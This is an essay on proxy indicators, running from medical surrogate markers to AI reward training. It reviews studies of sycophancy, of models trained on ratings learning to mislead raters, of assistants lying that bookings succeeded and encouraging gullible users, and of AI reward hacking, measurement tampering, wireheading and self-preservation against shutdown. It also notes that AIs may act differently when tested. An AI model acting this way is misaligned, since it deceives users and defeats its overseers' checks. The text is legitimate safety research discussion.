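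*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that a treatment can improve a marker on average, and the marker can improve the outcome on average, while the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the marker. Suppose a drug works this way and raises the marker by one point in 80% of patients, for whom each point prevents 5 deaths per 1,000. In the other 20% it lowers the marker by one point, and for them each point prevents 50 deaths per 1,000. The average marker rises by 0.6 points, and a one-point rise in every patient would prevent 14 deaths per 1,000. But the drug prevents 4 (80% of 5) and causes 10 (20% of 50), a net increase of 6 deaths per 1,000.

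Researchers have since worked out conditions under which the paradox cannot occur. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists several, along with bounds on the share of people whom a treatment could harm even though their marker improves. The bounds matter because a drug that helps on average can still harm some patients.

### Markers that proved reliable

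The three trials are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often surrogates fail. Some surrogates have worked well. In a Scandinavian trial that Fleming and DeMets describe, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Baker and Kramer note that statins, the class of drugs that includes simvastatin, lower both cholesterol and the rate of cardiovascular events. Similarly, low-dose diuretics, which lower blood pressure, reduced heart attacks and strokes in large trials.

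These markers are trusted because researchers repeatedly measured both the marker and the outcome for the same kind of drug. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* sets out a ranking of such evidence used by agencies that decide which treatments to fund. A plausible biological explanation ranks lowest, followed by a correlation between the marker and the outcome among patients. The strongest evidence comes from many randomised trials showing that treatments with larger effects on the marker also had larger effects on the outcome.

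A biomarker trusted for one class of drug isn't necessarily reliable for another. Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin after the menopause lowers cholesterol, but a randomised trial found that it increased heart disease. Baker and Kramer suspect that the therapy makes blood clot more easily.

For many approved drugs, nobody has established whether the surrogate behind the approval predicts what happens to patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious condition on the basis of a surrogate, provided that the company later runs a confirmatory trial. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025) reports on 50 such approvals outside cancer between 2013 and 2024. Three had ended in withdrawal, 28 were still provisional, and 19 had become regular approvals. Ten of those 19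 again rested on a surrogate, so only nine of the 50 drugs had gained regular approval on evidence of how patients fared.

An earlier study, led by Joshua Wallach of Emory University, looked at 37 markers that the FDA lists as possible main endpoints in trials for chronic diseases. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reports that for 59% of the markers, the team found no published analysis pooling trials of the marker and the outcome. It found strong evidence for few of the others. The markers may still be good, and there is a case for acting before the evidence is in, since a patient with a fatal disease may not live to see the end of a ten-year trial.

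### Cost as a stand-in for need

The same substitution can happen in software as well as in drug treatment. Many American health systems use algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, which seemed a reasonable indicator of need because sicker people usually cost more.

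The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care and so received less of it. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black people made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff, and the researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if the programme had treated equally sick patients alike.

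This is a patterned label error, and predicting cost more accurately would have left it in place. The researchers instead worked with the manufacturer to change what the algorithm predicted. With a version trained to predict a combination of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% smaller. Developers could find and repair the fault because the medical records contained a better measure of need than cost. The software also had no goal of its own and took no action to change anyone's costs.

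### Rewards for better blood tests

Reinforcement learning offers a closer example of a system that acts on its indicator. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, which doctors treat partly with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) used intensive-care records to train a policy that chose a dose of each every four hours. The policy gained 15 points if the patient survived and lost 15 if the patient died. Because this reward came only at the end, the researchers added smaller rewards along the way for improvements in two indicators, the SOFA score and lactate. The SOFA score rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

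The policy received a reward of 0.125 points for a one-point fall in SOFA. For a change of Δ in lactate, it received −2 tanh(Δ), or about 1.5 points for a fall of one unit, as much as for a 12-point fall in SOFA. Because this formula levels off for large changes, the policy can gain reward without lowering lactate overall. If lactate jumps by four units in one period, the policy loses 2 points. If lactate then falls by one unit in each of the next four periods, the policy gains 6.1 points. That leaves a net gain of about 4 points, although the patient's lactate is back where it started.

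The reward for survival limits this but doesn't remove it. Survival is worth 30 points more than death, so a swing that added 10 percentage points to the risk of death would cost 3 points on average and still pay. (The calculation ignores the slight discount on later rewards, and it is no evidence that the trained policy learned to do this.)

Later evaluations raised a more basic doubt about whether anyone could tell if such policies were good. Researchers can't give untested doses to patients, so they estimate a policy's results from old records, using the patients whose doctors happened to choose similar doses. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman et al., 2019) warns that very few such patients may remain when the policy differs from normal practice over a long series of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*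 (Luo et al., 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. A policy's apparent quality depended heavily on the choice of reward and evaluation method, and random policies sometimes scored higher than trained ones. A good score on the records is therefore weak evidence that a policy would save patients, though these results don't show that the policies would harm them.

### A drug does not search

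Prentice's point about treatments carries over to AI most directly, with an AI's actions corresponding to the treatments. Suppose smiles track happiness when a robot serves customers well. That is as little evidence that they track happiness when the robot stimulates customers' faces as the statin trials were about hormone therapy. Developers who want to rely on an indicator need evidence for each kind of action the system might take, including kinds it hasn't discovered yet.

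Medicine's failure rates don't carry over to AI, because a drug like flecainide has a fixed chemical effect. In CAST, people searched for ways to reduce extra heartbeats by developing drugs that suppressed them, then trying those drugs on each patient until one suppressed the beats. They searched over only three drugs and a few doses, and still selected treatments that killed people. An AI system with an indicator concept could search over far more options and continue after its developers had stopped testing it.

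Drug trials also have an advantage that tests of AI systems may lack. A pill works the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial, so a result in 15,000 patients is good evidence about similar patients outside the trial. A capable AI might be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently.

Finally, the researchers in all three trials could count deaths, which are hard to dispute. A trial of a machine built to produce happiness would have to rely on questionnaires, which are just another indicator. Helpfulness is harder to measure than deaths but easier than happiness, because a developer can check later whether a piece of advice worked.

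## Does training on human approval make a model helpful?

Developers usually reward an assistant based on what a rater or user thinks of an answer soon after reading it, rather than waiting to see whether the advice worked. This tends to make models more helpful, because people can often tell a good answer from a bad one. But people may approve of an unhelpful answer or reject a helpful one when they can't tell the difference, or when they would rather hear something else.

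### What approval training achieves

Much of the evidence that approval training works is circular. Raters prefer the answers of models trained on ratings, but they might do so even if the training had only taught the models to be charming. Tasks with known answers are a better test.

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll describe such a test in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). They trained a language model to read a long story, choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. Their reward model was trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and had no answer key. The language model's accuracy still rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%.

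Approval training can reduce sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had a version of Anthropic's Claude 1.3 write up to 32 answers to each prompt, and kept the one that scored highest with the reward model used to train Claude 2. Choosing from more answers generally made the chosen answer less likely to defer to a user's opinion on a factual question or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards what they wanted to hear.

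### When raters can't check the answer

Fluri and his colleagues were re-examining an experiment that researchers often cite as evidence that ordinary training on ratings teaches models to mislead people. In that experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about stories and solve programming problems. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on ratings.) They hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

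| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong outputs had become more convincing. The trained models invented statistics that evaluators found persuasive. They also argued consistently for the wrong choice, whereas the earlier versions sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Some faulty programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote. This may be because the programming reward went to any program that passed the problem's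 two easiest tests, a rule that imitated how students had checked programs in a pilot study.

Fluri and his colleagues found a serious flaw in the story experiment. The training code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to fewer than 500 tokens each. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained could learn much about which answers were true, so there was little left to reward except persuasion. The accuracy of 72% came from a newer model, Llama 3.1, with the full stories restored. When the researchers shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

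In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original team argued that many companies also have to shorten their training texts. The team had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article.

The criticism covers only part of the evidence, because Fluri and his colleagues retested one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The evaluators in that study had the story and still accepted more wrong answers. The original experiment is therefore good evidence that training a model to persuade a judge who can't check its answers will produce answers that fool people, but weak evidence that ordinary training on ratings does this. In the repaired version, giving correct answers was a practical way to win approval, and the model learned to do it.

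The natural remedy is to help raters check the model's work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which raters who saw an AI model's criticisms of a program caught more bugs than raters working alone. But raters may not be able to tell whether a criticism is correct. One proposal is to have another AI criticise the criticism, which helps only if the second criticism is easier to judge than the first. Experts with unlimited time would do better, but Wen and colleagues consider them too expensive for large-scale training. Developers could still have experts rate a sample of the kinds of answer that ordinary raters most often misjudge.

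### When people prefer agreement

Sharma and colleagues readily found sycophancy in five AI assistants of 2023, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA 2 fell by as much as 27%. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote famous poems, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

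To see whether ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that crowd-workers had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the crowd-workers' choices with the formula that reward models use, but replaced the difference between the two scores with the sum

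α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃,

where φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and α is the weight of that feature. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

In a further experiment on 266 common misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error higher than the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and weren't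 allowed to look anything up, so their errors look more like failures to check the facts than a preference for flattery.

Agreement is also often the right response, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by grading the validity of users' claims in three collections of ratings. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

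| Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd-workers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Users of the website Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose voters strongly preferred replies that affirmed their invalid moral and interpersonal claims. This may be because they were judging replies to their own messages, but the three collections also differ in other ways. Who gives the ratings and what the developer asks them to judge seem to matter a great deal.

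Developers could try to correct the reward model instead of the raters. Suppose matching the user's beliefs has a weight of 0.24 in the formula above, which corresponds to the 6-point effect, and truthfulness has a weight of 0.20 (an invented figure). A false answer that matches the user's beliefs then beats a true one that doesn't about 51% of the time. If developers set the weight on matching beliefs to zero, the true answer wins about 55% of the time.

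This correction also removes the reward for agreeing with users who are right. A better one would apply only when the user is wrong, but someone would have to know when that is. Corrections for length have a similar problem. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site learned to write longer, worse answers. Length is much easier to measure than flattery, but some questions need long answers.

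Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction. Before the Claude 2 reward model scored an answer, they added a passage in which the user asks for the truth and the assistant agrees to give it. The reward model then picked out truthful answers better, but still much worse than a perfect judge would. Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect.

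### Training on users' reactions

Companies can also train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings cost the companies nothing and come from the people the assistant is supposed to help. But a user may know less about a subject than a trained rater, and is more likely to have a personal stake in the answer.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could go wrong when a model is trained on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave feedback, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the assistant on the conversations that received especially good or bad feedback. Carroll later worked on the re-examination of Wen and colleagues' experiment.

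In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the assistant for encouraging them. The researchers then made only 2% of these users "gameable", meaning they would reward this encouragement, and gave them backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the assistant. The assistant learned to encourage the gameable users while giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

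The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed in ordinary safety training, which made little difference even when it supplied 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of booking.

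These results show that people who reward harmful answers could affect what a model learns even if they are rare, as long as the model can recognise them. All the users were simulated, so the results don't show how many real people would reward such answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI had a milder problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

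The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks the model's memory of past conversations may make sycophancy worse in some cases. This is the company's early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes.

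Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations, which generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive test results, despite the testers' concerns.

The trial with users could hardly have settled the matter, because it measured thumbs-up rates, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval in ways that don't help people will score better on a test that measures approval. Only the expert testers judged the model's behaviour by another standard.

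OpenAI afterwards said it would change how it checks models before release. It would add tests for sycophancy, consider blocking a release over problems of behaviour or personality even when user trials look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try certain updates early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI also promised to refine its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy. It reported there that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. If 2% of them were gameable in Williams and colleagues' sense, that would be 10 million people.

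### What newer models do

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad measurement. It checks models' replies to 969 opening messages against rules for healthy conversation, which forbid flattery, deference to doubtful claims, and posing as a substitute for human company, among other things. Some of the messages are taken from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest are rewritten from them. The first release, in May 2026, covered 22 models, and the current version covers 26.

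The best models have improved quickly. The lowest rate of violations fell from 27.2% in April 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to 13.8% in September, for xAI's Grok 4.7. Nineteen months earlier, xAI's Grok 3 had violated 67.3% of the checks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 19.2% in September. Anthropic's Claude Opus models changed little between February and September, from 30.8% to 28.6%, and the open models from DeepSeek and Qwen stayed at around 60%. Across all 26 models, replies broke the rule against flattery in 54% of the checks that tested it.

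These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had led older models to break the rules. They also say that a violation marks behaviour linked to risk, not proven harm. The messages have been public since May, so a company could have trained on them. But Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also did best on longer conversations that the researchers had kept private, so their progress doesn't seem to come only from training on the test. Letting a model reason for longer made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 violated 30.8% of the checks without extended reasoning and between 30.9% and 31.6% with it.

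Personalisation is a newer source of pressure towards sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on claims that deserved correction or at least a challenge. When they placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore be more sycophantic in practice than in a test that starts from a blank conversation.

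### What a rating leaves out

A user who rates an answer straight away can't yet know how the advice will affect their judgement or relationships. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that even a brief conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were in the right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews research with the same result and reports that participants trusted the sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. A developer who relied on their opinions would have trained the model to be more sycophantic. However, willingness to repair a conflict is only an indicator of how a relationship will turn out, and some participants may have been in the right.

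Sycophantic language doesn't always lead to worse decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people who consulted the standard model made more accurate choices on questions with a correct answer, even though the model was measurably sycophantic. It evidently left them better informed than they would have been alone. Their choices also became more alike on average, whereas one would expect them to diverge if the model had simply reinforced each person's first opinion. This convergence was weaker with a deliberately more sycophantic version. The paper notes that the results could be worse on subjects closely tied to identity, such as politics.

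Developers could collect ratings after the consequences of the advice are known. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that language models should aim at users' well-being, proposes surveying volunteers days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only after validating the measures. Delayed ratings would catch advice that sounded good and failed. But they would provide far less data than the thumbs-up button, and many other events in those weeks could affect people's answers.

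The delay also has to be long enough. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and kept rating the assistant after deciding. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings, so the assistant learned to play down the dangers. The researchers acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic. A follow-up after a week might reward the same advice, and one after twenty years would come too late to use in training.

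### A goal, a habit or a mistake

We would expect a model whose goal is approval to be sycophantic. But *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word has traditionally implied calculated insincerity for personal gain, and a model's behaviour alone doesn't establish a motive. The model might instead have a habit of agreeing, or be honestly mistaken about the facts or about what helps people.

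Research on when sycophancy appears supports the habit explanation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models after each stage of training. Models learn to imitate example answers in an early stage called supervised fine-tuning, and preference training comes later. On three tests of sycophancy, the models scored at least 92% as high after supervised fine-tuning as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

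In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models. They found that models rarely abandoned an answer when challenged before they had learned to act as assistants, but that every later version gave way. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models at that early stage often gave up correct answers. Both teams found the behaviour in models that had not yet had any preference training.

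This makes it less likely that sycophancy in general comes from a goal that rewards created. Approval training could still be part of the cause, since developers may take the example answers from existing models, as OpenAI sometimes does, and those models may have had approval training themselves. The GPT-4o episode also suggests that a change in rewards can make an existing tendency much stronger.

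Some apparent sycophancy could be a reasonable response to evidence. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may treat a user's challenge as a sign that its first answer was wrong. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the model is 80% sure of its answer, an objection should lower its confidence to 40%, and it should probably reconsider. If it is 99% sure, its confidence should fall only to about 94%. Yao and colleagues found, however, that when an objection named an alternative answer, most of the assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, which a model weighing the evidence sensibly would not do.

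A mistake about the facts also doesn't explain why a model's verdict changes with its audience. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent evaluations of a piece of content with what they told a user who presented it as their own. The models sometimes softened a negative judgement for the user, and more often withheld it. They may still have been mistaken about what helps, if they treated kindness as more useful to the user than criticism.

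Williams and colleagues' models may have made that kind of mistake. Their written reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when the researchers had made this very hard to argue. But the reasoning may have been a rationalisation, and Williams and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

The same models also showed the behaviour that looks most like having approval as a goal. They treated gameable users differently from others, and when the filter removed lies about bookings, they found another way to avoid bad ratings. But each change came from further training, which strengthens whatever has earned approval, so a collection of separate habits could produce the same pattern. The experiment on OpenAI's o3 described earlier is better evidence of a goal, because the model's behaviour followed what it had come to believe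 about the grader.

Even a single model may be sycophantic for more than one reason. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the model's replies identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. Replies that look alike can therefore come from different processes. For example, a model might give way to an objection out of habit but praise a bad poem because it misjudges what would help the poet.

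## How are measurement tampering and wireheading related to indicator goals?

A capable AI whose goal is high ratings could flatter its raters, but it might also drug them, edit the table that stores their ratings, or change the number that a program computes from the table. Researchers have separate names for these failures, but in each one the AI exploits the causal chain from the value through the indicator, the sensor and the record to the reward. Where an AI would interfere with the chain depends largely on which step its goal is about.

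### Where an AI can intervene

A shop robot that earns reward for customers' smiles could interfere at several points between the customer's brain and its own reward. It could give the customer a drug, which might produce a sincere smile, or fix the customer's face into a grin regardless of what the customer felt. Holding a photograph in front of the camera or editing the log would be measurement tampering, and overwriting the reward would be wireheading.

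A coding model can produce the indicator (passing tests) without the value (working code) by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. A model that rewrites the tests is tampering with the measurement, and one that overwrites its own score is wireheading.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *perverse instantiation* for cases where an AI does what people asked for, but in a destructive way they did not foresee. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI asked to make people smile. It ignores the things that usually make them happy and acts instead on their facial muscles, which gives a frozen smile, or on their brain chemistry, which might give a sincere one. Wireheading is another case, because manipulating a reward signal is one way to maximise it.

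An AI has a reason to intervene at the step its goal is about or at any earlier step, because the effects pass down the chain. Intervening at a later step doesn't advance the goal. For example, an AI that wants real smiles has no reason to fake the camera feed, since a fake feed doesn't add any smiles. The table shows which interventions would serve which goal.

| What the goal is about | Drug people so that they smile sincerely | Force their faces into smiles | Fake the camera feed or the log | Overwrite the reward |
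|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Depends on what counts as happiness | No | No | No |
| Smiles | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Log entries reading "smile" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The uncertain entry reflects the error Hibbard admitted in 2012, that a machine could satisfy people by changing them. The drug serves the goal if the AI's concept of happiness covers any pleasant feeling, whatever its cause, but not if the concept requires people's lives to go well by their own standards.

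"Yes" means only that an intervention would work, and the AI will presumably prefer whichever is easiest. An AI that wants reward could drug every customer in the shop, but changing one number is much easier. So a goal about a later step gives the AI more ways to cheat, but may give it less reason to manipulate anyone's face.

The table also leaves out interventions that serve a goal indirectly. Suppose the developers will switch the robot off if the camera shows a shop full of frozen grins. A robot that wants smiles then has a reason to fake the feed, because it can produce more smiles if it stays on. Even an AI with a value concept might deceive its developers if it expected them to replace it with something worse. Tampering is therefore some evidence of a goal about the reading, but not proof.

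The absence of tampering also doesn't show that the AI has the right goal. If developers built a camera that nobody could fool, a robot that wanted smiles would be unaffected, because it had no reason to fool the camera. Secure sensors protect against the problem in one column of the table, but not those in the two columns to its left.

### From the rat's lever to the delusion box

The idea of wireheading goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They ran wires into rats' brains and gave the rats levers that sent a current through the wires. Hibbard (2014) recounts in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the rats went to great lengths to press the lever or to avoid pressing it, depending on where the wire ended. In later experiments, rats chose stimulation over food to the point of starvation, and rats that could give themselves cocaine behaved similarly.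 Eating normally stimulates a rat's reward centre, and the lever provided that stimulation without food.

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned this into a mathematical problem about AI. In the usual theory of reinforcement learning, the agent receives observations directly from its environment. Ring and Orseau placed a *delusion box* in between. The box is a function

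d: O → O,

where O is the set of possible observations. When the environment sends an observation e, the agent receives d(e). The agent itself writes the program for d, as part of each action it takes. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to output whatever it likes. A shop robot could make the box replace every camera frame with a picture of delighted customers.

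Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is reward will use the box. The reward is part of its observation and lies between 0 and 1, so the agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least p per step, because the agent gets 1 if the box is there. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in any world without a box. Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

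p > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is about 91% sure. An agent can become that sure by exploring its surroundings.

The same problem arises without a reward signal. Ring and Orseau describe a "goal-seeking" agent, which gets one unit of utility the first time its observations meet some condition, halved for each step of delay. Suppose the condition is a certain sequence of views of smiling customers. The box could show this sequence in two steps, while producing it by serving people would take six. Because the box is four steps quicker, the agent will use it once p exceeds 2^(2−6), or one in 16.

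This agent doesn't seek reward, but its goal still depends on what it observes. An agent that wants to predict its observations will also use the box, because it can program the box to show something predictable. Ring and Orseau found one exception, an agent that seeks knowledge. It wants observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible, and it would learn little from a program it wrote itself.

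### How strong is the argument?

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, says these arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau seem to agree, since they call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments". They also assume, rather than derive, that the agent will have explored enough to be confident the box exists.

A more important limit is that the agent maximises reward by definition, but a system trained on reward may end up with a different goal. If it wanted real smiles, for example, it would have no reason to use the box.

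It might seem that a wireheading machine would at least be harmless, like a rat that ignores everything except its lever. Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt this. The agent that wants reward has to change only the reward in its observations, so it can still see the world accurately and reason about it. (The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do have to blind themselves.)

They then consider what happens if the environment can alter the agent's own program. In a simplified case, the program can be either the original or a "simpleton" that always sets the box to report a reward of 0. The original agent gets full reward as long as its program stays intact, so the ideal agent behaves exactly as if its only goal were to survive. The goal-seeking agent is harder to predict, but it might look for a safe place before it uses the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could do so by hiding, negotiating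 or eliminating threats.

Bostrom argues that an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips can always gain something, after it has apparently made them, by becoming more certain that there are ten. In the same way, a machine with its reward fixed at the maximum could keep making that reward a little more secure. It would do less to secure its reward if it looked only a few steps ahead, because long-term preparations would be worth less to it.

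### Tomatoes that only look watered

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small gridworld containing a simple delusion box and trained agents in it. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns reward for each plant that looks watered. The delusion box is a bucket in one cell. An agent that steps there puts the bucket over its head, which makes all the plants look watered. The researchers also kept a hidden score of how many plants really were watered.

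"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, training each for a million steps, repeating the training 20 times and discarding the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to alter their own observations instead of watering the plants, so they earned a high reward but did badly on the hidden score.

The bucket counts as both measurement tampering and wireheading, because the measurement comes from the agent's own view. In the shop, a robot could tamper with the measurement without wireheading, by faking the developers' camera feed while still watching the real customers through its own camera.

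The researchers acknowledge that the test may seem unfair, because the agents had no way to know that the bucket was a trick rather than an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. This is label error, since the reward depended on how the tomatoes appeared. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find a delusion box within easy reach, but not whether the trained agents had a goal about watered-looking tomatoes or only a habit of going to the bucket.

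In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) repeated the test with four language models from 2025. The models saw the grid as text and chose their moves without any training on the task. The prompts did not explain the game's purpose or how to earn reward. Each game lasted up to 50 steps, and the figures are averages over 100 games.

| Model | Reward (tomatoes that looked watered) | Hidden score (tomatoes that were watered) |
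|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

GPT-5-mini's reward was almost four times its hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao describe this gap as consistent with exploiting the observations. Qwen3-235B-Instruct showed no gap and watered more tomatoes than the others.

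These results are weaker evidence than they may appear. An agent that stayed under the bucket would have earned close to the maximum reward, but no model scored anywhere near that, so the models seem to have visited the bucket without staying. Some may have wandered into it, since nobody had told them to water tomatoes. A model could also use the bucket because it misunderstood the game. In another game from the same set, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on a test of whether it would let people interrupt it, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect.

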